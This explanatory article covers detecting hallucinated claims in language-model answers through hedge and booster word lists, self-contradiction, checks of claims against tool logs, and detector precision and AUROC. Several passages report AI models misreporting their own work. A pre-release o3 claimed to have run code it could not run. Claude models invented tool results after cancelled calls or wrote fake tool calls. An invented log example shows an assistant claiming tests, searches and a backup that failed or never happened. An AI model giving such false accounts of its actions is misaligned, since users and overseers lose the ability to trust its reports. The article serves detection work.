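# Detecting Hallucinated Claims in Language Model Output by Indicator Phrases, Self-Contradiction and Numerical Grounding

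## Fabricated claims and what they can be checked against

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that generates text in reply to text. Some of what these programs write is false or has no basis in the data they had, but it reads as fluently as the rest. Researchers call this hallucination. Hallucination detection means trying to find such text automatically, usually one claim at a time. A claim is a single statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. Detectors differ mostly in what they compare a claim with, and that choice limits what even a well-built detector can establish.

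### How a model produces an answer

A model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats. The model learns these probabilities by training on a very large body of text, then through further training that rewards good answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that current reasoning models can write a long chain of thought before they reply, and that they learn to catch some of their mistakes there. But the model writes its chain of thought by the same token-by-token process, which doesn't require a sentence to have a source.

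In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They trace such errors to two causes. The first is statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them by seeing them. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a fair estimate of the share that never appear in it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a model with only that training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The second cause is grading. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points more on average than abstaining. Models tuned to do well on such tests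 learn to guess. Recent models also show the trade-off between guessing and abstaining. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without reference material, and so gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, separates hallucination from human misinformation on the ground that the model has no intent to deceive and no awareness of its errors. The claim about awareness may be too strong, since Kalai and colleagues cite work in which a model's internal activations carry usable signals of whether a statement is accurate. Some detectors rely on such signals.

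### Tool calls, tool results and the tool log

Many systems let the model use data from outside its training. The developer describes tools to the model, which are programs that, for example, query a database, search the web or do calculations. To use one, the model outputs a structured request, called a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything itself. The developer's application or the provider's server runs the tool and adds the returned data, called the tool result, to the conversation, and the model continues from there. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each call contains the tool's name, the input and an identifier that links the call to its result.

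OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a set of common formats for monitoring generative AI systems, gives a simple example. A user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a tool named get_weather with the location "Paris", the tool returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model writes a sentence that includes the temperature. The number 57 is now in both the model's sentence and the tool log, which records which tools were called, with what arguments, and what they returned. The application writes the log as events happen, whereas the model writes its sentence afterwards, token by token, and could have written 75 instead of 57.

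Some logs make claims easier to check than others. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, a result may be structured data with named fields or plain text, and it can carry a flag marking an error. A program can compare a claim with a named field far more easily than with a paragraph. The standard recommends, but does not require, that applications log tool use for audit. Because arguments and results often contain private information, OpenTelemetry's format lets users filter or shorten the recorded messages, but if a result is removed, claims about it can no longer be checked against the log.

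### What counts as a hallucination

The standard terms come from research on summarisation and similar tasks, where the model works from a given text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, and distinguishes two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that may well be true but that the source neither supports nor contradicts, as when a summary mentions that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the article never mentions China.

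In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had trained annotators examine five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by neural systems and one by a journalist. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information not found in the article, were wrong. Those systems are now obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

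Their definition of "intrinsic" remains more useful. It covered any misuse of material in the source, not only contradiction. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" from an article that mentioned Khan as a likely candidate and Boris Johnson as the mayor. The system combined details from the article into a claim the article didn't support. A misattributed number is the same kind of error, because it appears in the tool results but belongs to another quantity, period or experiment.

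Open-ended questions have no single source text to check answers against, and definitions of hallucination began to diverge. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that anyone using the term should first specify a reference by stating what counts as true, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown relative to that reference. In one of their examples, an article reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. The summary gives the correct revenue figure but falsely claims that the company exceeded expectations.

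Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations and exclude those whose truth is unknown. For a system that is supposed to answer from its tools, a wider definition is more useful, one that counts any claim the available evidence contradicts or does not support, even though some hallucinations will then be true statements. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from a vendor of monitoring software, uses this definition because an application that promises grounded answers cannot verify what the model adds to the evidence. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a related proposal to separate hallucination from factuality entirely, since hallucination can be judged from the evidence the model was meant to use, without the outside authority on the world that judging factuality requires.

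A claim is unsupported if a check found no source for it. Calling it fabricated is a much stronger charge, that the model produced it without any source. A figure missing from the tool results may have come from the user's question, an attached document, a calculation or the training text. To prove fabrication in general, a detector would need a record of everything that shaped the answer, including the training data, and no detector has that. Claims about the log itself are an exception. If the log is complete and contains no email search, then a claim to have searched the email is fabricated. Usage in the literature is looser. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), for example, applies "factual fabrication" to any response that real-world information cannot verify.

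### An invented example

The following case is invented. A user asks a model about a company's finances, and the model calls a database tool, which returns four values:

| Field | Value returned |
|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 4,812,300,000 |
| Revenue, 2024 | 4,402,100,000 |
| Operating margin, 2025 | 0.181 |
| Employees | 12,460 |

The model then produces this answer:

> "Revenue rose 9.3% to $4.81 billion in 2025. The operating margin was 18.1% in 2024. Headcount is about 12,500. The company spent $640 million on research."

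The answer has four sentences but at least five claims, because the first sentence gives both a growth rate and a level. How to split an answer into claims is a design decision, as Liu and colleagues point out. The split should preserve how firmly the answer states each claim, because "about 12,500" and "12,500" are different claims. The section on Proof-Carrying Numbers explains how to do this when matching figures to tool results.

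### Three comparisons

The simplest detector uses only the answer. It looks for indicator phrases, wording that its designers treat as a sign that a claim may be fabricated, or for hedges, words such as "probably" or "I think" that express uncertainty. It needs no log and no second run of the model, so it works on any text from any system. Even in principle, it can only show that answers with similar wording have tended to be wrong, because the sentence about research spending would be identical if the tool had returned a research budget of 640 million. The usefulness of this correlation depends on how closely a model's tone follows its accuracy. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had found a surprising number of cases in which its Opus 5 model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

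Comparing the answer with other statements by the same model takes more work. The detector may find these statements elsewhere in the same answer or get them by asking the question again, which multiplies the computation needed. A self-contradiction is a pair of statements by the same model about the same thing that cannot both be true, so at least one must be false, and no outside evidence is needed to establish this. The three birthdays are an example. The contradiction does not reveal which statement is false, though, and they may all be. Agreement is even weaker evidence. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The correct answer is 1, but a detector that had sampled only 2s would have found the answers perfectly consistent.

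A tool log lets a checker compare the answer with a record the model did not write. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, contrasts this check, which analyses what the system executed, with other methods, which analyse the text of a response. For the claim "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline", the log can show whether the search ran and whether it returned three messages, but "about the deadline" may be the model's own reading of them. Basu therefore sorts claims by the kind of evidence behind them. A claim that repeats tool output must match the recorded value. For an inference, the check can confirm only that the premises are in the record. A claim that nothing was found requires an empty result, and a claim citing an outside source requires that the system fetched it. The check flags claims with no evidence.

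This is the only comparison that can link a particular claim to a particular piece of evidence, and for numbers the match can be exact. It still requires a complete log and matching the claim with the right entry. A check that only tests whether a number appears somewhere in the results will pass a misattributed number, and most unsupported numbers in AI-written papers are misattributed. The log also can't establish that the tool's results are correct, so an answer can match an outdated database perfectly and still be wrong.

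### Measuring a detector

A detector may flag a claim as fabricated or let it pass. Its recall is the share of fabricated claims that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of other claims that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged claims that are fabricated. Some systems certify claims as correct instead, and their precision is the share of certified claims that are correct. Recall and the false positive rate describe the detector, while precision also depends on how common fabrication is.

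Take 1,000 claims of which 50 are fabricated, and a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%:

| | Fabricated | Not fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flags, 40 are right, a precision of 30%. In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and a share *b* of fabricated claims,

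precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Better recall would barely improve precision. A detector that caught all 50 fabrications would still raise 95 false alarms, for a precision of 34%. To reach 80% precision at the original recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1%.

Many detectors give a score instead of a verdict. Researchers often evaluate these with the AUROC, which is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC compares one wrong answer with one right answer, it doesn't depend on how rare errors are. The detector in the table, treated as a score with two values, has an AUROC of 0.85 even though 70% of its flags are wrong.

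Test sets can inflate precision in the same way. Basu's benchmark has 1,200 scenarios with an injected hallucination and 600 clean ones. The detector in the table would reach 94% precision on that mix.

The problem gets worse as models improve. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI put the hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra at 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company briefly changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% before restoring them, and two Stanford researchers complained that the documentation barely describes the test, so the exact values deserve little weight. But if the original figures were shares of fabricated claims, the same detector's precision would drop from 53% on Sol to 26% on Astra. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, the computer scientist Dan Klein also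 worries that the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

One response, which Langfuse recommends, is to run free, rule-based screens on everything and pass what they flag to an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output. If the judge had the same error rates as the detector in the table and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 32 of the 40 correct flags and about 10 of the 95 false ones. Precision would rise to 77%, but recall over both stages would fall to 64%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, however. Langfuse warns that a judge can share blind spots with the model it is judging, especially when both come from the same family.

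## Hedges and confident words as warning signs

A phrase-list detector counts how often an answer uses words or phrases from a list, turns the count into a score and flags the answer if the score passes a threshold. This section covers lists of hedges and their opposites, boosters such as "definitely". Some lists also include phrases that report an action, such as "I checked the file", which the next section covers.

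### From a word list to a score

One of the few fully published sets of matching rules comes from a study with a different purpose. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models decide who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from the forum Reddit. They wanted to know, among other things, whether retelling a dispute changed how confidently the models explained their verdicts. Their list has 12 hedges ("might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain", and any word beginning with "seem" or "appear") and seven boosters ("clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably", "absolutely"). The score is

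net stance = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / words.

The program ignores capital letters and skips texts shorter than 20 words. It matches at word boundaries, so "maybe" doesn't also count as "may". It also drops a match if "not", "no", "never" or a similar word occurs among the three words before it. Take this invented answer of 25 words:

> "The outage probably began on 3 May. The engineers did not clearly establish why, because they could not recover the logs. The vendor certainly knew."

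The program finds one booster, "certainly", because the "not" in front of "clearly" cancels that match. It finds three hedges, "probably", "could" and "May". The score is 100 × (1 − 3) / 25 = −8, which looks very tentative even though only "probably" expresses doubt. "May" is a month, and "could" describes what the engineers were unable to do. The negation rule doesn't cancel "could" because the "not" comes after it.

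In an answer this short, each match moves the score by 4 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured far smaller effects. Retelling a dispute in the third person raised the average score by 0.082, or roughly one extra booster per 1,200 words. An average over thousands of explanations can reveal a shift that small, but a single paragraph's score mostly reflects whether one or two words happen to be in it. The study compared averages, so it needed no threshold, but a detector that classifies individual answers needs one. Its designer can set the threshold sensibly only by scoring answers already known to be right or wrong.

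Choosing the words is also difficult. "Reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" were candidates for the hedge list until a manual review of 200 occurrences found none that expressed uncertainty. Models wrote "your reaction is reasonable" to state a judgment, not to hedge one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that such choices may not carry over to other subjects, and that their list only partly captures multi-word hedges. For example, "I'm not entirely sure, but" contains none of the list's 12 terms.

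Longer lists have gaps too. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, a study of hedging in seven languages, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini phrase correct answers at four levels of confidence. Only 67.5% of the English phrasings contained a term from a published list of hedges. Some of the rest were meant to sound highly confident, so the list missed less than a third of the real hedges, but probably still many.

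The invented answer about a company's finances in the previous section scores zero because it has no hedges or boosters from the list. Yet it contains a margin from the wrong year and a research budget that no tool returned.

### Two small tools

PolicyLayer, a company that sells access controls for AI tools, keeps a catalogue of tools that models can call. One entry, *check_hallucination*, describes a program that scores hedge phrases "that correlate with hallucinated outputs", returning a number from 0 to 1 and a risk level. The entry doesn't list the phrases or give a figure for the correlation, so a user can't tell what a score of 0.7 means.

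AI.Sentinel, a software library that screens the messages of AI applications, has rules for types of claim as well as for tone. Its documentation, *Hallucination detectors (9)*, describes a detector for stale knowledge, which flags wording such as "currently", "as of today" and "the latest version is X". Such facts go out of date fastest, and a model may repeat what was true when its training data ended. But the detector has no information about where a claim came from. If a tool returned the version number a second earlier, "the latest version is 4.2" is correct but may still be flagged. The developers warn of a high false-positive rate, assign these flags low severity and recommend logging them. They class the detector as "semantic", so it presumably does more than match strings.

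A second AI.Sentinel detector, which the developers class as rule-based, flags percentages and other statistics that have no source in the context the application supplied, so it is partly a grounding check. On the company example, such a rule could rightly flag the $640 million for research. It could also flag the correct 9.3% revenue growth, because the model calculated that percentage from two revenue figures the tool returned. The developers rate this detector medium. A third detector looks for hedged statements that conflict with a firm assertion in the same response. The developers describe its output in the documentation as "helpful in audit but rarely actionable".

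### Two opposite theories

A detector based on a phrase list relies on a theory about which words signal a hallucination. The check_hallucination tool assumes that hedges do, because a model's uncertainty partly shows in its wording. The opposite theory is that confident words do, because a model that lacks a fact still produces the fluent, assertive sentence that usually follows similar questions. A detector using the net stance score would flag very negative answers under the first theory and very positive ones under the second. If its designer picks the wrong theory, the detector will do worse than guessing.

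Writers often cite a statistic for the second theory. Yaseen writes in *Your AI Sounds Most Confident Right Before It's Wrong* that models are 34% more likely to use words like "definitely" and "certainly" when they are wrong. Yaseen cites no study for this figure, and web searches find no primary source. The post also contradicts the figure by describing fabricated claims as coming "with no change in tone whatsoever".

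Even if the 34% figure were true, it would be of little use. If 5% of answers were wrong, an answer containing a confident word would have a 6.6% chance of being wrong. If such words appeared in 30% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones, a detector that flagged them would have an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

Axios makes the weaker claim that inaccurate answers are written in "polished, hyper-confident language". This is a problem for readers, but a detector can use such language as a warning sign only if accurate answers sound different.

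The first theory has a problem too, because hedging can be a matter of genre. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 150 human essays with 75 written by four recent models. It separates markers that tie a claim to some evidence from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but lacks that link. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the models' essays as in the human ones. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which told the models, but not the human writers, to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. But if a line in the prompt can add hedges throughout an essay, those hedges are weak evidence that any particular claim is doubtful.

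### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

Both theories treat a phrase as having a fairly fixed relation to error. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They set aside what people understand by a phrase and asked how often a model is right when it uses it. For a phrase *W*, a question set *D* and a model *M*,

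marker confidence(*W*, *D*, *M*) = right answers containing *W* / all answers containing *W*.

If a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers and 150 of them are right, the marker confidence of "fairly certain" is 75%. Even if a model uses "perhaps" in a way no human would, the phrase is still informative as long as the model uses it consistently.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and several smaller open ones, on seven datasets covering common sense, general knowledge, arithmetic, medicine and law. The prompt required every answer to contain exactly one phrase expressing confidence or doubt. They measured each phrase's accuracy on one part of a dataset, used it to predict accuracy on other questions, and averaged the gaps between predicted and actual accuracy. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points within the same dataset and 17.7 points when the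 phrase accuracies came from a different dataset. Asking the models to give their confidence as a percentage instead produced an error of 16.6 points and didn't require measuring any phrases first.

Even with a calibration error of only 8.2 points, the phrases may be poor warning signs. If a model were right 80% of the time whichever phrase it used, every phrase would have a marker confidence of 80% and the calibration error would be close to zero, but the phrases would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The real models were not that extreme, but within a dataset the standard deviation of their phrase accuracies was on average only a fifth of the mean. Phrase accuracy also rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on a dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76, so the accuracy of "probably" largely reflected how hard the questions were.

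A detector could still work despite that if the phrases kept the same order of risk across datasets, so that "possibly" was always riskier than "likely". They mostly didn't. The rank correlation between datasets, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.21. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.37. More accurate models were more consistent, so current ones may do better.

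Liu and Cohan (2026) at Yale repeated the exercise in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 11 datasets and 13 mostly newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They replaced accuracy with the model's own confidence, which they estimated by sampling new answers to the same question. They rated the model as more confident in a sentence when fewer of the new answers contradicted it. A phrase's value is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. This tests whether the words match how consistently the model answers, but a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

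The values again transferred poorly, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of phrases looked much better than in Hong Kong, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But Liu and Cohan had told the models to hedge only when uncertain, and they counted "no hedge" as a phrase. When "no hedge" was excluded, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the five models they single out, only the small Qwen3-1.7B kept its ranking.

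So the main signal that carries over from one subject to another is whether the model hedged at all. This may explain some of the difference between the two studies, because the Hong Kong study's prompt required a marker in every answer, which left few unhedged answers as a reference point for the ranking. It also suggests that, in a phrase list, a yes-or-no feature may work about as well across subjects as a graded scale from "possibly" to "almost certainly".

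### The case for reading hedges

The strongest evidence for hedges as warning signs comes from Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 hard multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to law. Each model had to write a short step-by-step explanation, choose an answer and state its confidence as a percentage. The prompt also told it to hedge precisely if it was uncertain. The researchers then removed the percentage and had an LLM judge, Llama 4 Maverick, read the question and the rest of the response and rate from 0 to 1 how certain the response sounded.

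They compared these ratings with the stated percentages and with the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. Averaged over all 80 models, hedges scored roughly 10% better than the second-best method on both calibration and AUROC. Using hedges also requires only one answer per question.

The results for individual models are less one-sided. These are the AUROCs for six of them:

| Model | Share of answers right | Hedges, read by a judge | Stated percentage | Token probabilities |
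|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.570 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 26% | 0.760 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| Grok-3 beta | 77% | 0.774 | 0.790 | 0.703 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 84% | 0.726 | 0.733 | 0.791 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 85% | 0.741 | 0.776 | not available |

Hedges have a large lead for the weak models and none for the strong ones. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often ignore the instructions or leave out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tends to rate such responses as highly uncertain, and many of them are wrong. The high AUROC then comes from the judge detecting botched responses, even though the model may have expressed no doubt. This artefact must account for some of the average lead over all 80 models, though nobody has measured how much. The analysis also dropped an average of 17% of responses because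 the software couldn't extract an answer or a confidence score from them.

Hedges still help identify wrong answers in strong models. Their AUROC near 0.75 is well above guessing, and stated percentages did no better for GPT-4.1. But hedges are a modest basis for flagging individual answers. A yes-or-no detector with an AUROC of 0.75 might catch 60% of wrong answers and flag 10% of right ones. If 5% of answers are wrong, only 24% of its flags would be correct. Hedges also worked less well in law, history, philosophy and psychology, where fabricated facts are most likely to be the problem. The AUROC was over 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health.

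### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. The Hong Kong and Yale studies assigned a value to each phrase and tested whether that value held on other questions. The 80-model study did not test this. It used one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and one judge with a fixed reading of each phrase, and tested whether more tentative responses were more often wrong. That can be true even if "probably" means 60% on MMLU-Pro and 85% somewhere else. A deployed detector with a fixed threshold does need the values to hold on other questions, because its users' questions will differ from the ones used to set the threshold.

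A judge also uses more information than a word list does. It can understand "I'm not entirely sure, but" and can tell the month of May from the hedge "may". In the 80-model study, it also saw the whole explanation. Its instructions were to rate only how certain the response sounded, but muddled reasoning or its own knowledge of the subject could easily have lowered its rating. Tao and colleagues checked the judge on template sentences of the form "Laura believes it is highly likely that…", where it ordered 13 expressions sensibly. The test was small, as they acknowledge, and it can't show what the judge responds to in a real explanation.

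The prompt may matter most. All three studies told the models to use hedges, whereas most users just ask their question. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared the two situations on three sets of short factual questions without answer options. Several of the same researchers had worked on the 80-model study. The AUROCs for two OpenAI models were:

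| Model | Question set | Spontaneous hedging | Hedging on instruction | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 mini | NQ-Open | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120b | SimpleQA | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | NQ-Open | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-120b | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The instruction to hedge helped every time. It helped Qwen3-235B even more, raising its AUROC on SimpleQA from 0.51 to 0.70. Without the instruction, several results are close to guessing. Stated percentages matched or beat instructed hedging in all six rows, whereas instructed hedging did better on average over 80 models. These figures may overstate how well hedging works, because the researchers counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence. An answer of "I don't know" therefore raises the AUROC, although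 it contains no claim to check.

An operator who controls the prompt can get some benefit by asking the model to hedge. But phrase lists are usually applied to text from someone else's system, where the detector has to rely on spontaneous hedging.

In the same paper, Tao and colleagues trained a small language model on human ratings to turn a hedged sentence into a confidence score from 0 to 100, as an alternative to both the list and the judge. Its scores typically differed from human ratings by about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt, and it costs almost nothing to run. The test was fairly easy, though, because the researchers kept only 1,622 of 10,000 hedged expressions, those for which at least three ratings fell within an accepted range. This removed most of the expressions that people read differently.

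People interpret hedges differently. Annotators in Terranova and colleagues' study gave a range for how confident the model sounded that its answer was correct, and for English these ranges were 23 points wide on average. Japanese speakers gave confident expressions lower values than speakers of most other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave the most tentative expressions higher values. A list translated from English would therefore be a poor guide to answers in Japanese.

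Terranova and colleagues also ranked the methods by calibration, using multiple-choice questions in all seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by resampling, hedges and stated percentages. This agrees with the finding of the 80-model study by Tao and colleagues that hedges are better calibrated than stated percentages, but contradicts its finding on token probabilities. The results probably differ because the two studies measured different probabilities. Tao and colleagues averaged over every token of the response, including the explanation, so their score partly reflects how predictable the prose was. Terranova and colleagues used only the probabilities at the point where the model chooses between A, B, C and D.

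### Changing the phrases without changing the errors

A model generates "probably" in the same way as any other word, so training can make the word more or less common without teaching the model any new facts. Training often pushes models towards confident wording. Terranova and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models, the programs that score answers during training, tended to give confident answers higher scores.

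Liu and Cohan found a similar separation between wording and confidence using only a prompt. They told four models that the models were good at sensing their own uncertainty, an instruction that earlier work had found to bring hedging closer to what human readers expect. With this prompt, the phrases became harder to tell apart by the model's underlying confidence. The relative spread of their confidence values fell in all four models, from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B.

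Training can also strengthen the link between hedges and errors. Tao, Yeh and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to hedge, which improved both its calibration and its AUROC. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, consistently improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages. The effect depends on whether the training rewards hedging on answers the model tends to get wrong or just rewards a cautious tone.

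If a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and hedges in 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, a detector that flags hedges raises 150 flags, with 40% precision and 60% recall. Suppose the developer then trains the model to be more direct, and two-thirds of the hedges disappear from right and wrong answers alike. The detector now raises 50 flags, 20 of them on wrong answers. Its recall has fallen to 20%, but its precision is still 40%, so a reviewer who spot-checks the flags won't notice a change. Anyone who tracks the number of flags will see it drop by two-thirds and may conclude that the new version hallucinates less, although it still gets 100 answers wrong.

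## Reports of actions the model never took

Phrases such as "I ran the code", "I checked the file" and "the tests passed" report events. If the event involved a tool, the tool log should contain an entry for it, which a program can look for. A program cannot check a hedge such as "probably" this way, because no log entry could show whether it was the right word.

### The o3 investigation

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), Chowdhury and colleagues at the non-profit research lab Transluce report tests of an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had no tool for running code. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. The model gave a long number and, when the user pressed it, said it had checked the number with a Python program. The number was divisible by 3. The model then blamed a copying error and claimed that the real prime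 was lost because it had already closed the program.

To collect more cases, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the user and steer the conversation towards such claims. This produced over 1,000 conversations, which they searched with automated classifiers and Docent, Transluce's tool for finding patterns in large sets of transcripts. They found 71 transcripts containing a claim by o3 that it had run code on its own laptop.

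That is at most 7% of the conversations. The simulated users were trying to provoke the behaviour, so this isn't the rate for ordinary use. The count also includes only claims that mention a laptop, and a model can claim to have run code without mentioning one.

Transluce suggested several causes. Training that rewards correct final answers may also reward a model for acting as if it had a tool. OpenAI's reasoning models also typically had no access to their chains of thought from earlier turns. When a user asked how the model had found a number, it had no record to draw on and may have produced a plausible account instead. If so, asking a model whether it ran the code is a poor way to find out.

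That version of o3 is now history. Newer models invent tool use much less often in their developers' tests, but they still do it.

### From the phrase to the log entry

In Transluce's conversations, the phrase alone was enough to identify a false claim, because a model that cannot run code is wrong whenever it says it has. In a system with tools, most such claims are true. A coding assistant that has just run the tests will normally say so, and flagging every "I ran" would produce mostly false alarms. A detector can still use the phrase to find claims, but it needs to check each one against the log before flagging it.

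Action phrases also remain useful indicators across changes of tone better than hedges do, because "I ran the tests" is true only if the model ran them, however direct it sounds. Training can still make the phrase rarer. The model might instead write "The change works", which may suggest to a reader that it tested the change but contains no action phrase for a checker to find.

The check has four steps:

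1. Find the action verb and its object, such as "ran" and "the integration tests".
2. Name the tools that could have performed the action. The developer has to write this mapping in advance. General tools complicate it, because a command-line tool can read a file, run tests or send an email.
3. Look in the log for a call to one of these tools, with matching arguments, that came before the statement.
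4. Confirm that the call succeeded and returned something that fits the claim.

Suppose a coding assistant has this log, which is invented:

| Call | Tool | Arguments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_file | test settings | 84 lines |
| 2 | run_tests | unit | 41 passed, 0 failed |
| 3 | run_tests | integration | cancelled by the user |
| 4 | search_email | from Alice, "deadline" | no messages |
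| 5 | fetch_page | vendor's release notes | error: timed out |

The assistant then writes:

> "I read the production settings and ran the unit and integration tests, which all passed. I found Alice's email, which sets the deadline for Friday. I checked the vendor's release notes and backed up the database."

| Claim | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the unit tests, which passed | Call 2, with 41 passes | Supported |
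| Read the production settings | Call 1, on a different file | Flag: other arguments |
| Ran the integration tests, which passed | Call 3, with no result | Flag: cancelled call |
| Found Alice's email | Call 4, with no messages | Flag: empty result |
| Checked the release notes | Call 5, with an error | Flag: failed call |
| Backed up the database | Nothing | Flag: no call |

Only one of the six claims is true. A simpler checker that looked only for a call to the right tool would pass five of them, because only the backup claim has no such call.

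The fourth step depends on the claim's verb. An empty result supports "I searched your email" but contradicts "I found Alice's email". After the timeout, "I tried to open the release notes" would have been true. A call can also succeed when the task fails, so the checker has to examine the result as well as the error flag. If a test program runs normally and reports three failures, the log supports "I ran the tests" but contradicts "the tests passed".

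Cancelled calls and timeouts are harder to judge. If the user stops a delete command partway through, some files may already be gone even though the log contains no result for the model to report. The model's claim "I deleted the old files" would then be unsupported but might be partly true.

In 2026, users of Claude Opus 4.8 reported that it had invented results after cancelled calls. The reports are plausible, since a cancelled call leaves no result where the model would normally find one, and an invented result reads like a natural continuation. A report with a complete log could prove that this happened once. Without the log, a reader can't rule out that the call finished before the cancellation took effect. User reports also can't establish how often it happens, because people write about the sessions that went wrong and not the many that went normally.

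### False alarms and incomplete records

A model can use many action verbs truthfully without having used a tool. "I looked at your argument" and "I ran through the options" are figurative. "I checked the arithmetic" may describe the model's own reasoning, and "I read the contract" is true if the user pasted the contract into the conversation. A model may also write in someone else's voice, such as when it drafts an email for a manager that begins "I reviewed the figures last night", where "I" refers to the manager.

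Other false alarms occur when the checker searches the wrong log. The claim "I fixed this bug yesterday" may refer to an earlier session. Many systems also let a model hand part of a task to another model, whose calls may be logged separately. Unless the checker can search all of these records, it should report "no entry found" rather than "fabricated".

The opposite danger is that the model invents the record. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes earlier Claude models that often wrote fake tool calls and results into their answers, as if a database had replied. A checker that searches the conversation for text resembling a tool result could accept these as evidence, so it needs the log that the application wrote.

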